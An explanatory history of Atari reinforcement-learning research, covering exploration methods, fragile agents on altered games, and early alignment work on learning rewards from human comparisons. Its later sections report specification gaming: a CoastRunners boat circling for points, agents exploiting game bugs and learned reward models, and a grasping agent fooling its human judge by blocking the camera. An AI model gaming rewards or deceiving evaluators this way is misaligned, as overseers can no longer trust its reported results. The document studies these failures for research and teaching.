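*Montezuma's Revenge* was the most famous of the games that agents could not play at all, and DQN had scored nothing on it. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy, and climb another ladder to reach a key before earning any points. DQN explored by pressing buttons at random. If just twenty decisions had to be exactly right, each with 18 possible actions, random play would succeed about once in 10²⁵ attempts. Many routes lead to the key, so the true odds are better, but 200 million frames were still not enough.

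A person playing *Montezuma's Revenge* already knows what a key and a ladder are for, but the agent doesn't, and its score provides no clue to the goal until it reaches the key. The game therefore came closer than most Atari games to testing whether an agent could work out a goal unaided.

The usual remedy was to give the agent an extra reward for reaching situations it had not seen before, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. By 2018 the best such method averaged 11,347 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game researchers all used as their test. Ali Taiga, Fedus and colleagues (2020), in *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods In The Arcade Learning Environment*, tested several of these bonuses on the same base agent. The bonuses raised scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* but brought no meaningful gain over random exploration across the wider set of games.

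A team at Uber took another approach. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, argued that agents with novelty bonuses forget where they were making progress. Suppose an agent stands between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders into the east maze and explores all of it. The bonuses on the way back to the middle of the west maze are used up, so nothing draws the agent there again, even though everything beyond that point is still new. Go-Explore avoids this by keeping an archive, and its first phase repeats four steps:

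1. The program chooses a situation from the archive, with some preference for promising ones.
2. It returns to that situation by loading a saved state of the emulator.
3. It takes random actions from there.
4. It adds any new situations to the archive, with the moves that led to them, and replaces an old route whenever it finds a better one.

The program keeps the archive small by shrinking each screen to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey and treating screens that look the same after shrinking as one situation. This phase uses no neural network. It found 37 rooms on average, compared with 22 for the best earlier method.

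The first phase produces only lists of moves, as the Brute did, and they are just as brittle. In the second phase, a neural network learns to imitate several of these lists while the game adds some randomness. These networks averaged 35,410 points. The team then added some facts about the game to the archive, such as the player's position, the room number and how many keys the player held. The average rose to 469,209, and some networks passed the human world record of 1,219,200.

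Critics objected that Go-Explore had solved an easier problem. Sticky actions were meant to stop programs from exploiting determinism, but Go-Explore exploited it throughout its search and also reloaded saved states. Its rivals had dealt with randomness from the start of training. Some critics called the first phase little more than exhaustive search, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues later grouped Go-Explore with methods that "side-step the exploration problem". Go-Explore's team replied that almost any simulator can save and reload its state, that robotics researchers train in simulators anyway, and that only the final policy needs to be robust. They added that earlier search programs with full access to the emulator had scored zero on this game.

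The original networks had faced only random waits at the start of a game. When the team tested them with sticky actions and no further training, the average score fell from 35,410 to 19,540. After retraining with sticky actions, it recovered to 33,836, or 281,264 with the added facts about the game. This answered the critics' doubts about whether the final policies could handle randomness. The objection to the search still stands, because Go-Explore showed how to find a solution when one can save and reload the game, and real tasks rarely allow that. Toromanoff and colleagues required the same conditions in training and testing for this reason.

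Results on *Pitfall*, a jungle game with 32 treasures spread over 255 rooms, show how much the added facts mattered. Most agents learned to stand still, because they lost points by moving long before they earned any. When Go-Explore was given the player's position and the room number, it visited every room and produced policies that scored over 21,000. When it was given only the shrunken screens, it found 22 rooms and no treasure, probably because many rooms look identical.

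### Agent57 and the last six games

In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first learning agent to pass the usual human baseline on all 57 games of the standard set. It did so without saved states or facts about particular games. Like earlier agents, it trained on a sum of two rewards:

r = r_game + β · r_novelty

Here r_game comes from the score and r_novelty is a bonus for unfamiliar situations. The new part was that the agent learned 32 policies at once, each with its own β and discount factor γ. Before every episode, a simple rule usually selected one of the policies that had recently scored best. An agent could thus explore heavily in one game and hardly at all in another, or explore more at first and focus more on the score as it learned.

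*Skiing* shows why the discount factor, γ, mattered. The player has to pass through every gate on a slope, and each missed gate adds five seconds, but the game reports the result only at the bottom. With γ at 0.99, a penalty 1,000 decisions away counts for about 0.00004 of its value, so missing a gate appears to make no difference. At 0.9999, it counts for 0.90. Using such a high γ for every game made training unstable, but Agent57 could reserve it for the games that needed it.

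Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also changed how they averaged scores. They capped each game's score at 100%, so that a very high score in one game could not make up for a low score in another. MuZero, another DeepMind agent, had a higher uncapped mean than Agent57 (5,662% against 4,766%) and a higher median. But it played *Venture* no better than chance, and its capped mean was 89.9%, while Agent57's was 100%. The capped mean is the better summary for a benchmark of general competence.

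Agent57 needed an enormous amount of practice. It passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, to do so on *Skiing*. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), a successor called MEME reduced the experience needed to reach human level about 200-fold. In *Alien*, MEME averaged 41,049 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had 3,094 after a billion, less than half the human score.

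The evaluation followed some of the advice from 2017 and ignored the rest. Agent57 had all 18 actions and got no special signal for losing a life. But it played without sticky actions, and its final score for each game was the highest average it reached at any time during training. The human baseline was still the old one, which its designers acknowledged might understate what people can do. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the choice of human decides the verdict:

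| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| DQN | 0 |
| Usual human baseline | 4,753 |
| Agent57 | 9,352 |
| Go-Explore, screens only, sticky actions | 33,836 |
| Average human expert | 34,900 |
| Go-Explore, with facts about the game, sticky actions | 281,264 |
| Human world record | 1,219,200 |

Agent57 scored almost twice the usual baseline, about a quarter of the expert average and less than 1% of the record.

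### Too few training runs

Training many times would reduce the effect of chance on the results, but Toromanoff and colleagues estimated that one run through all the games takes more than a year on a single graphics processor, so most teams did only a few runs.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, argued that the field was ignoring the resulting uncertainty. Papers compared means or medians as if they were exact, and some apparent improvements could have been luck. Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting a range with every average. They also proposed the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. A few huge scores affect it less than they affect the mean, and it uses half the data, more than the median does.

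Agent57's designers trained it six times on each game, more than most researchers did. In *Private Eye* it averaged 79,716 against a human score of 69,571, with a spread of 29,515 between runs. If that spread is a standard deviation, the uncertainty in the average (its standard error) is about 12,000 points, more than the 10,145-point margin over the human score. By the same calculation, the standard error in *Skiing* was about 250 points, and the margin was 134. Another six runs might well have left Agent57 below the human baseline in one or both games, which would have lowered its headline count from 57 games to 56 or 55 even though the agent was just as good.

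In 2023, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter proposed Atari-5, which saves computing time by using five games to stand in for the full benchmark. Atari is still a reference point in 2026 for research on measurement and stability in reinforcement learning. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites both Atari-5 and the original benchmark, and *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the problem of losing a good policy during training, which had already spoiled comparisons on *Centipede* in 2017.

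## 2016 to 2025: agents tested on altered Atari games

Tests with sticky actions showed that DQN did not depend on a memorised list of moves. But researchers still trained and tested each agent on one game, with the same screens, rules and goal. In 2016 a group of cognitive scientists argued that testing agents this way hid a large difference between what an agent learns from a game and what a person learns. Over the next decade, several teams looked for that difference by altering games after training.

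### New goals for *Frostbite*

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) used the game *Frostbite* as their example in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. The player has to build an igloo and get inside before time runs out, while the ice floes keep moving. DQN practised for 924 hours and the professional tester for about two, yet DQN scored less than a tenth as much. Later versions of DQN reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score, but they also needed a lot of practice. The version that reached 83% was below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play, and at 19% after 116 hours.

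Two of the paper's authors also tried the game. Each watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and practised for no more than 20 minutes. Their best games earned 7,810 and 6,710 points, while the tester had averaged 4,335. This informal trial had only two players and compared their best games with the tester's average. DQN's low score is also weak evidence, as Daley and Amato's retraining showed. Neither problem affects the main comparison much, because DQN had nearly 500 times as much practice as the tester.

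Lake and colleagues then listed eleven new goals for someone who already knows *Frostbite*. These included getting the lowest possible score, finishing as close as possible to 300 points without going over, and beating a friend by only a little. Others were to die quickly, complete every level at the last moment, touch each floe exactly once, or teach a friend the game. A person could immediately attempt any of these, though not necessarily well.

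The list rests on the idea that understanding a game means having a model of it, which is knowledge of what the objects are and what each action will cause. This model isn't tied to a particular goal, so a player can use it to plan for any goal. DQN learns only to estimate how many points will follow each action, and those estimates are of little use for a different goal. For example, an agent that always picked the lowest-valued action would not reliably get the lowest score, because each estimate assumes that the agent will play for points from the next move on. The network also has no estimates relevant to the goal of touching every floe exactly once.

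The list was a thought experiment, and DQN was bound to fail it because the network had no input for specifying a goal. But Lake and colleagues also made a testable prediction that changing the colour or appearance of the objects would ruin DQN's performance unless it was retrained.

### *Breakout* with small changes

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) compared two agents on *Breakout*. One was A3C, a successor to DQN that learns from several copies of the game at once but doesn't build a model of it. The other, the Schema Network, builds a model by learning small rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick. To choose its moves, it picks a reward it can reach under those rules and works backwards to the actions that would produce it. The rules describe objects and their close neighbours, so they still apply when the layout of the screen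 changes.

The team trained both agents on ordinary *Breakout* and tested them, with no further training, on four variations. In one, the paddle sat a few pixels higher. Another had a solid wall in the middle of the screen. In a third, the bricks formed a single group that reappeared in a random place after each hit. The last had no bricks, and the player had to keep three balls in the air.

| Variation | A3C, pixels only | A3C, pixels and object labels | Schema Network |
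|---|---|---|---|
| Raised paddle | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Moving target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Juggling | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

In another experiment, the agent gained or lost a point for hitting a brick, depending on the brick's colour. The two kinds of brick were mixed at random during training. For the test, the researchers put all the bricks that gained points on one side and all those that lost points on the other. An agent that had learned what caused the reward should have aimed for the side that gained points. The Schema Network aimed for that side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference for either side and averaged −3.8 points from pixels alone and 1.6 with object labels.

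These results support Lake and colleagues' view that agents with a model of the game transfer better, but the comparison was unequal. The Schema Network was given a list of the objects on the screen, so it didn't have to find them itself. For this reason, one version of A3C received object labels, which helped in some variations but not in others. Kansky and colleagues also give no A3C score for ordinary *Breakout*, so readers can't tell how much of its skill A3C lost in the variations. They trained A3C for 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what DQN had.

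Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an A3C agent to score over 400 points at *Breakout*. They then added shapes to the background that had no effect on the ball, the bricks or the paddle: a rectangle the size of a brick, a square that moved occasionally, green lines, or diagonals. With any of these on the screen, the agent scored at most 3 points.

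Giving networks already trained on *Breakout* more training on the altered game did not help much. At best, it took as long as training a new network from scratch. With the added rectangle, new networks consistently passed 300 points, while the previously trained ones struggled to pass 200 in the same time.

Gamrian and Goldberg then kept the agent unchanged and trained a second network to redraw each altered screen as an ordinary *Breakout* screen. The agent had scored 302 on the unaltered game, and with the redrawn screens it scored between 300 and 362 on all four variations. So it could still use the paddle skilfully, but it couldn't recognise the same situation when the background looked different. The method used some feedback from the altered games, since the researchers chose the version of the second network that gave the highest score. It was also less successful on *Road Fighter*,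 a car-racing game with several levels. An agent trained to over 10,000 points on the first level scored 0 on each of the next three with the original screens, and between 2,050 and 5,350 with redrawn ones.

Some Atari cartridges came with alternative modes that change the rules or the difficulty, so researchers could test agents on variations of a game without modifying it. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested DQN on these modes and found that it had become too specialised in the mode it trained on. Standard methods against overfitting, such as a penalty on large network weights, made what it had learned a more useful starting point for training on another mode.

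### The shortcut in *Pong*

The failures in *Breakout* show that agents depended on details that a person would ignore, but not which details or why. In *Pong*, researchers could be more specific. *Pong* is a simple form of table tennis in which each player moves a paddle up and down, and the computer controls the opponent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents with very good scores relied on the wrong object. It probably happens as follows:

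1. The game's program makes the opponent follow the ball. If the ball is below its paddle, the paddle moves down, and if the ball is above, it moves up.
2. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball, even while the ball is flying towards the agent.
3. Training rewards the agent for returning the ball, whichever of the two objects it used to work out where to go.
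4. The network comes to rely on the opponent's paddle. (The paddle is much larger than the ball, which may make it easier to pick out on a small grey screen.)

An agent's score in ordinary *Pong* doesn't show whether it follows the ball or the opponent's paddle, because the two move together. Delfosse and colleagues separated them in two ways. First, they made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, and the agent could no longer catch the ball. Second, they made a "lazy" opponent that stands still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits it back. This should make the game no harder and would hardly affect a player who watches the ball.

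The agents' scores fell sharply. In later tests by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), DQN went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15 when it faced the lazy opponent, in matches that end at 21 points. PPO, another common type of agent, went from winning by 18 to losing by 15.

Delfosse and colleagues also built agents that turn the screen into a list of objects and relations, such as the distance between ball and paddle, and choose their moves with a readable decision tree. When the researchers removed the opponent's position from the list, these agents had to use the ball, and the fault disappeared. This is good evidence that the fault came from relying on the opponent's paddle, rather than from unfamiliar scenes upsetting the network.

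Before these tests, researchers had often drawn heat maps of the screen to try to find out what an agent was using. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), Greydanus and colleagues made such maps by blurring one small patch at a time and measuring how much the network's output changed. Patches that changed it a lot appear bright. For a *Pong* agent, the ball and both paddles are bright. This shows that the network's output depends on those parts of the screen, but not how the network uses them, so the same map fits an agent that tracks the ball and one that mainly relies on the other paddle.

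In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed how researchers had used heat maps of game-playing agents and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They then tested some of these explanations by altering Atari games and checking whether the maps changed as predicted. They argued that heat maps can suggest ideas about an agent but cannot confirm them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the two methods by recording which objects an agent's network responds to and, after every million steps of training, testing the same agents on *Breakout* with changed colours.

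### Easier games, lower scores

The lazy opponent comes from HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. The games' source code is not public, but researchers can alter a game while it runs by overwriting the console's small memory, which stores values such as positions and colours. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) explains that *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, stores the colours of its cars in memory cells 77 to 86. Setting them all to 0 turns every car black. *Pong* stores the opponent's position in two cells, but only changes to cell 21 have an effect, because the game immediately corrects the other cell.

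By 2025 the collection had grown to more than 224 variations of 33 games, most of them meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. Blüml and colleagues explain why these variations reveal more about an agent than harder ones do. If an agent does worse on a harder game, the added difficulty may be the whole reason. But if its score collapses on a variation that people play as well as the original, or better, the cause must lie in what the agent learned, probably some regularity of the original game that has nothing to do with the task.

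They took six types of agent that learn from pixels, each trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and tested them on 32 variations of 17 games. For 15 of the games they also recruited people online. Of the 160 who finished, they kept 128, after excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. Each person played one game, with 10 to 15 minutes of practice, 15 minutes on the original and 15 minutes on one variation. To compare changes across games, Blüml and colleagues used this formula:

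change = ((M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)) / |M_old − R_old|

M is the player's score and R is the score of random play, each measured on the original game (old) and on the variation (new). Subtracting R adjusts for variations that give even a random player more points. In *Frostbite* with the ice floes lined up and held still, DQN's change is −96% and the human players' is +479%.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
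|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frostbite*, floes held still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| *Breakout*, paddle and ball red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| *Space Invaders*, shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| *Kangaroo*, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| *Pong*, lazy opponent | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
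| *Ms. Pac-Man*, different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on *Bank Heist*, where the variation added police cars, and clearly worse on *Ms. Pac-Man*, perhaps because they were tired or had grown used to a safe route through the first maze. IMPALA, a DeepMind method that gathers experience from many copies of a game, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents did even worse.

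The detailed results suggest that the agents were erratic rather than uniformly fragile. In *Breakout*, DQN and PPO scored slightly more than before when all the bricks were red, but almost nothing when the paddle and ball were red. In *Freeway*, people doubled their score from 18 crossings to 36 when every car was stopped. IMPALA managed 35, but PPO fell from 31 to 8 and C51, a relative of DQN, from 32 to 0. When the cars stopped at the edge of the screen instead, PPO made 39 crossings, C51 made 34 and IMPALA only 11. A player who knew that the point was to reach the other side would have found both versions easy. Changes also helped agents in a few games. DQN's score in *Star Gunner* rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when the flying enemies held still.

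The human study has weaknesses. Everyone played the altered game last, after almost half an hour with the original, and no control group kept playing the original, so some of the improvement may be practice. Participants also read a description of the game and its objective, and the sample screen for *Freeway* included a note that all the cars had stopped. No agent had this help. The study compares how well players cope with a change rather than how well they play, and the people were not good at most of these games. In *Space Invaders*, DQN still beat them after losing nearly 90% of its score, and in *Pong* its low score of −15 matched their average on the ordinary game.

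A more serious question is whether every variation was easier from the agent's side. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo climbs past monkeys and falling coconuts to reach her joey. She earns points for reaching him but also for punching monkeys, and Blüml and colleagues observe that agents learn to prefer punching. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safe, but it also removes the agent's main source of points. In the 2024 experiments, Delfosse and colleagues trained new PPO agents directly on several of the altered games:

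| Game and change | Original game | Altered game, no retraining | Trained on the altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| *Pong*, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| *Kangaroo*, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| *Donkey Kong*, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

Agents could clearly learn the altered versions of *Boxing*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Pong*, so their failures came from what they carried over from the original games. In *Kangaroo* and *Donkey Kong*, even agents trained on the supposedly easier version scored nothing, probably because they never reached the first reward by chance. Those two results are better evidence of poor exploration, the old problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, than of shortcuts. They are still evidence against the idea that an agent with 13,525 points in *Kangaroo*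 understood that the game is about a rescue.

### What people bring, and what agents lack

A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' paper had already objected that the comparison with people was unfair. The reviewer pointed out that a person comes to *Frostbite* after years of solving related problems, while DQN starts from nothing, so the two are learning different tasks. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point. They argued that people learn quickly because they never start from scratch, and that a machine meant to learn like a person needs comparable knowledge.

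In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play. They redrew a simple game to hide familiar visual cues, for instance by making objects hard to tell from the background, without changing its underlying structure. The time people needed to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than 20. A good part of the human advantage in *Frostbite* therefore comes from knowledge people had before they played, rather than from a better way of learning from points. That weakens any claim that DQN's learning rule is hundreds of times worse than a person's. It is a weaker defence of the claim that DQN understands the game, because a player who recognises a ladder from childhood experience still knows what the ladder is for.

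Another reply is that nobody trained these agents to cope with variety. An agent that has seen only one colour of paddle has no evidence that colour is irrelevant, and relying on the opponent in *Pong* works well as long as the opponent never changes. This is a fair defence of the algorithms, and researchers later tried to supply the variety with automatically generated levels. But it also means that a high score on one fixed game is no evidence that an agent could play a slightly different one, which is the main criticism of the benchmark. Training on the altered versions is only a partial remedy, because Blüml and colleagues warn that if HackAtari becomes popular, agents may overfit to its particular changes as well. *JAXtari* (2026), a newer set of Atari-style games, makes such changes easier to produce, which should give testers more of them to use.

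Some designs held up better than others. IMPALA's average score across the variations stayed above the usual human baseline, partly because it started so far above it. In *Breakout* it lost three-quarters of its score and still had about two and a half times the baseline. Its result against the lazy *Pong* opponent, 6 points compared with 9, is more impressive, but no experiment has isolated which part of its design or training was responsible. The readable agents that work from lists of objects had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. Colour changes had little effect on them, as one would expect, but they often failed when the game's behaviour changed.

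Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, identified one reason why a list of objects isn't enough. Such lists usually give each object's position on the screen. In *Asterix*, where the player collects cauldrons and other objects, a cauldron just to the player's right therefore has different coordinates on every platform, and the agent has to learn the same response many times. Derstroff and colleagues gave positions relative to the player instead. They trained agents on 13 unaltered games and tested them on HackAtari variations with no further training. The agent with relative positions lost 4% of its score, while the same network with screen positions lost 30%. Changing how positions were given thus avoided much of the brittleness without any training on altered games. But the network did not learn this representation itself, because the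 researchers read the objects directly from the console's memory and chose which one to measure from.

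## 2016 to 2018: alignment research starts to use games

The altered Atari games tested whether an agent could still earn points after the game changed. Around the same time, alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, began to ask whether the points measured the intended task at all. Games suited that question because a failure in a game harms nobody and anyone can watch it on video.

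Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out much of the agenda. They thought that debate about AI accidents had dwelt too much on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent machines, and they wanted problems that researchers could study with existing methods. They described five, using the example of a robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
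- Reward hacking: rewarded for seeing no mess, it shuts its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: it can't ask people about every object it might throw away.
- Safe exploration: it tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it uses harsh factory cleaning products in an office.

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Later authors also called it reward gaming or specification gaming. Amodei and colleagues expected it to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. One reason was Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. They also noted that agents were already winning some video games by exploiting glitches.

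### The boat in *CoastRunners*

The best-known example came six months later, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Most people take the goal of the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

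The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20% higher than human players' and higher than a boat could earn by completing the course normally, so on a table of benchmark scores it would have looked like a superhuman racer.

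Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, explain the failure as a case of bad reward shaping. Shaping means adding small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. It can change which policy is best, unless the extra reward has a form such as

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ measures progress, s is the present situation and s′ the next. This pays the agent for getting further along the course and charges it for going back, so with γ close to 1 a boat that returns to its starting point gains almost nothing. The targets in *CoastRunners* paid out on every lap of the lagoon and never charged anything.

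In its post, OpenAI concluded that designers often can't specify exactly what they want, so they reward something imperfect that is easy to measure. It suggested having agents imitate people, asking people for feedback, or training agents on many similar games so that they learn that races are usually about finishing. It also warned that the last approach could go wrong, because an agent that had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat doing so as minor where the stakes were higher.

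The post describes one agent in one game and doesn't give the number of training runs or human players. Its 20% margin also compares an agent trained for points with people who presumably wanted to win the race. Despite these weaknesses, the post shows that such a failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) still uses the example as a classroom exercise. The AI Incident Database classifies the incident's timing as "post-deployment", although the agent only ever ran in an experiment.

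### Glitches and a public list

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found a stranger case in *Q\*bert*, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. They trained networks with a simple form of evolution. The program makes 798 slightly altered copies of a network, lets each play one game, and combines the changes from the 50 best scorers to produce the next network. It evaluates only the final scores, not individual moves.

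One of the resulting networks completes the first level and then jumps from block to block, seemingly at random. The blocks start to blink and the score climbs to nearly a million points by the time limit, but the game doesn't move on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. Another network learned to wait until an enemy is close and then jump off the pyramid. The network loses a life, but the enemy follows and dies, which earns enough points to replace that life, and the network repeats this over and over.

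The network that scored a million points got a low score in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in how they started. A player who understood the bug would probably have triggered it more reliably. The network seems to have found a pattern of jumps that works from some starting positions. Hardly any of its games scored near its average of about 263,000 points.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues listed the discovery of this bug among their contributions, while OpenAI had presented the lagoon as a warning. Krakovna and colleagues explain that exploiting a loophole is a good sign for researchers who use Atari to develop learning algorithms, because the agent has found a new way to achieve the goal they gave it. But the loophole is a fault in the specification for anyone who wants the intended outcome, and a better algorithm is more likely to find it.

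They also concede that there is no objective way to separate an undesirable trick from a brilliant solution, such as AlphaGo's surprising move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. DQN's tunnel behind the bricks in *Breakout* and the boat's circles in the lagoon both collect a lot of points with little effort. The boat's circling counts as a failure only because people think a boat race is about finishing.

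Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a public list of such cases in 2018. Her announcement, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, restricts the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". It had about 60 entries by 2020. About 40 of the first 51 entries in an undated copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, come from games or simulations. Fifteen of these come from video games, including 11 from Atari. One exception is a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back.

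Games and simulators probably dominate the list because they let agents make millions of attempts at a reward written in code. The list leaves out every agent that did its task as intended, so nobody can use it to estimate how common specification gaming is. It is better evidence of how varied specification gaming is, although six of the 11 Atari entries come from three papers.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

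Amodei and colleagues had suggested an experiment in which an agent would learn Atari games from very few rewards, by asking, for instance, how many points it got when a particular enemy ship blew up. A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind went further and removed the score entirely. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which behaviour people would prefer. They covered the score on the screen with a black patch so that the agent could not read it. Training then combined four activities that ran side by side:

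1. The agent plays the game. The reward model assigns a reward to each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of it as possible.
2. The program selects pairs of short clips from the agent's play, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long. It prefers pairs on which three versions of the reward model disagree.
3. A person watches both clips and picks the better one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
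4. The program adjusts the reward model to fit these choices.

The fourth activity needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P(1 over 2) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, for example, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Training reduces a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising choice changes the model more. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

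For each of seven Atari games, contractors compared 5,500 pairs of clips, which took about five hours. Those clips contain 275,000 steps, roughly half a percent of the 50 million the agent played. Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on the game score itself and on synthetic labels, which a program produced by checking which clip had earned more points.

With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on *Beam Rider* and *Pong*. On *Breakout* they improved a good deal but reached only 20 points, or 50 with more labels. Human labels usually worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In *Enduro*, a racing game, the agent trained on human labels did better than the same algorithm trained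 on the real score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, so it learned little from the score, but the contractors rewarded it for getting closer to one. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run.

A more interesting experiment trained an agent to pursue a new goal in *Enduro*, staying level with the other cars. After about 1,300 comparisons, the agent drove almost exactly alongside them for much of the game, although changes in the background disrupted this. The goal resembles those that Lake and colleagues had invented for *Frostbite*, such as beating a friend by only a little. A person could attempt a new goal at once, while this agent needed 4 million frames of training. The method let people communicate a new goal through training, but the trained policy, like DQN, could not take instructions.

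The contractors didn't have to work out each game's goal either, because they played it for five minutes and received written guidance on good and bad play. For *Beam Rider*, they were told that shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. The Atari experiments therefore tested whether comparisons could convey a goal that the researchers had already put into words.

### Agents that exploited the learned reward

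A learned reward can have loopholes too. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training. The resulting *Pong* agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The labels covered only the clumsy play of untrained agents, so the reward model could not reliably score the more skilful play that came later.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, studied this problem on nine games. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert games tester, then trained with a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons per game. The demonstrations helped the agents begin to make progress on games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where comparisons alone had failed. The agents beat pure imitation in seven games and were "superhuman" in two, *Pong*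 and *Enduro*. The tester had lost the recorded *Pong* games by an average of eight points.

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not help significantly in any game, even though having a finished reward model from the beginning should have made learning easier. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

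*Specification Gaming Examples* reports that the reward model in *Hero* rewarded shots that barely missed a spider. It also reports that the model in *Montezuma's Revenge* gave reward slightly too early, for a move that seemed to lead to grabbing the key, and the agent made the move without taking the key. A model that learns from clips of nearly two seconds can easily reward the moments before a success instead of the success itself. This does no harm as long as the success always follows, but an agent that maximises the predicted reward can learn to reproduce those moments without succeeding.

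Reward hacking did not last when people or the synthetic labeller kept comparing clips during training. If an agent started to exploit a loophole, its clips showed this, the labeller marked them down, and the reward model changed. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that continuing feedback was effective at preventing reward hacking in Atari games. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had warned that fixing a learned reward in advance would give up the chance to correct it.

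The remedy works only if the labeller can recognise the exploit. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated grasping task in which the agent fooled the human judge by placing its robot hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) recounts how rewards learned from people later caused similar problems in language models.

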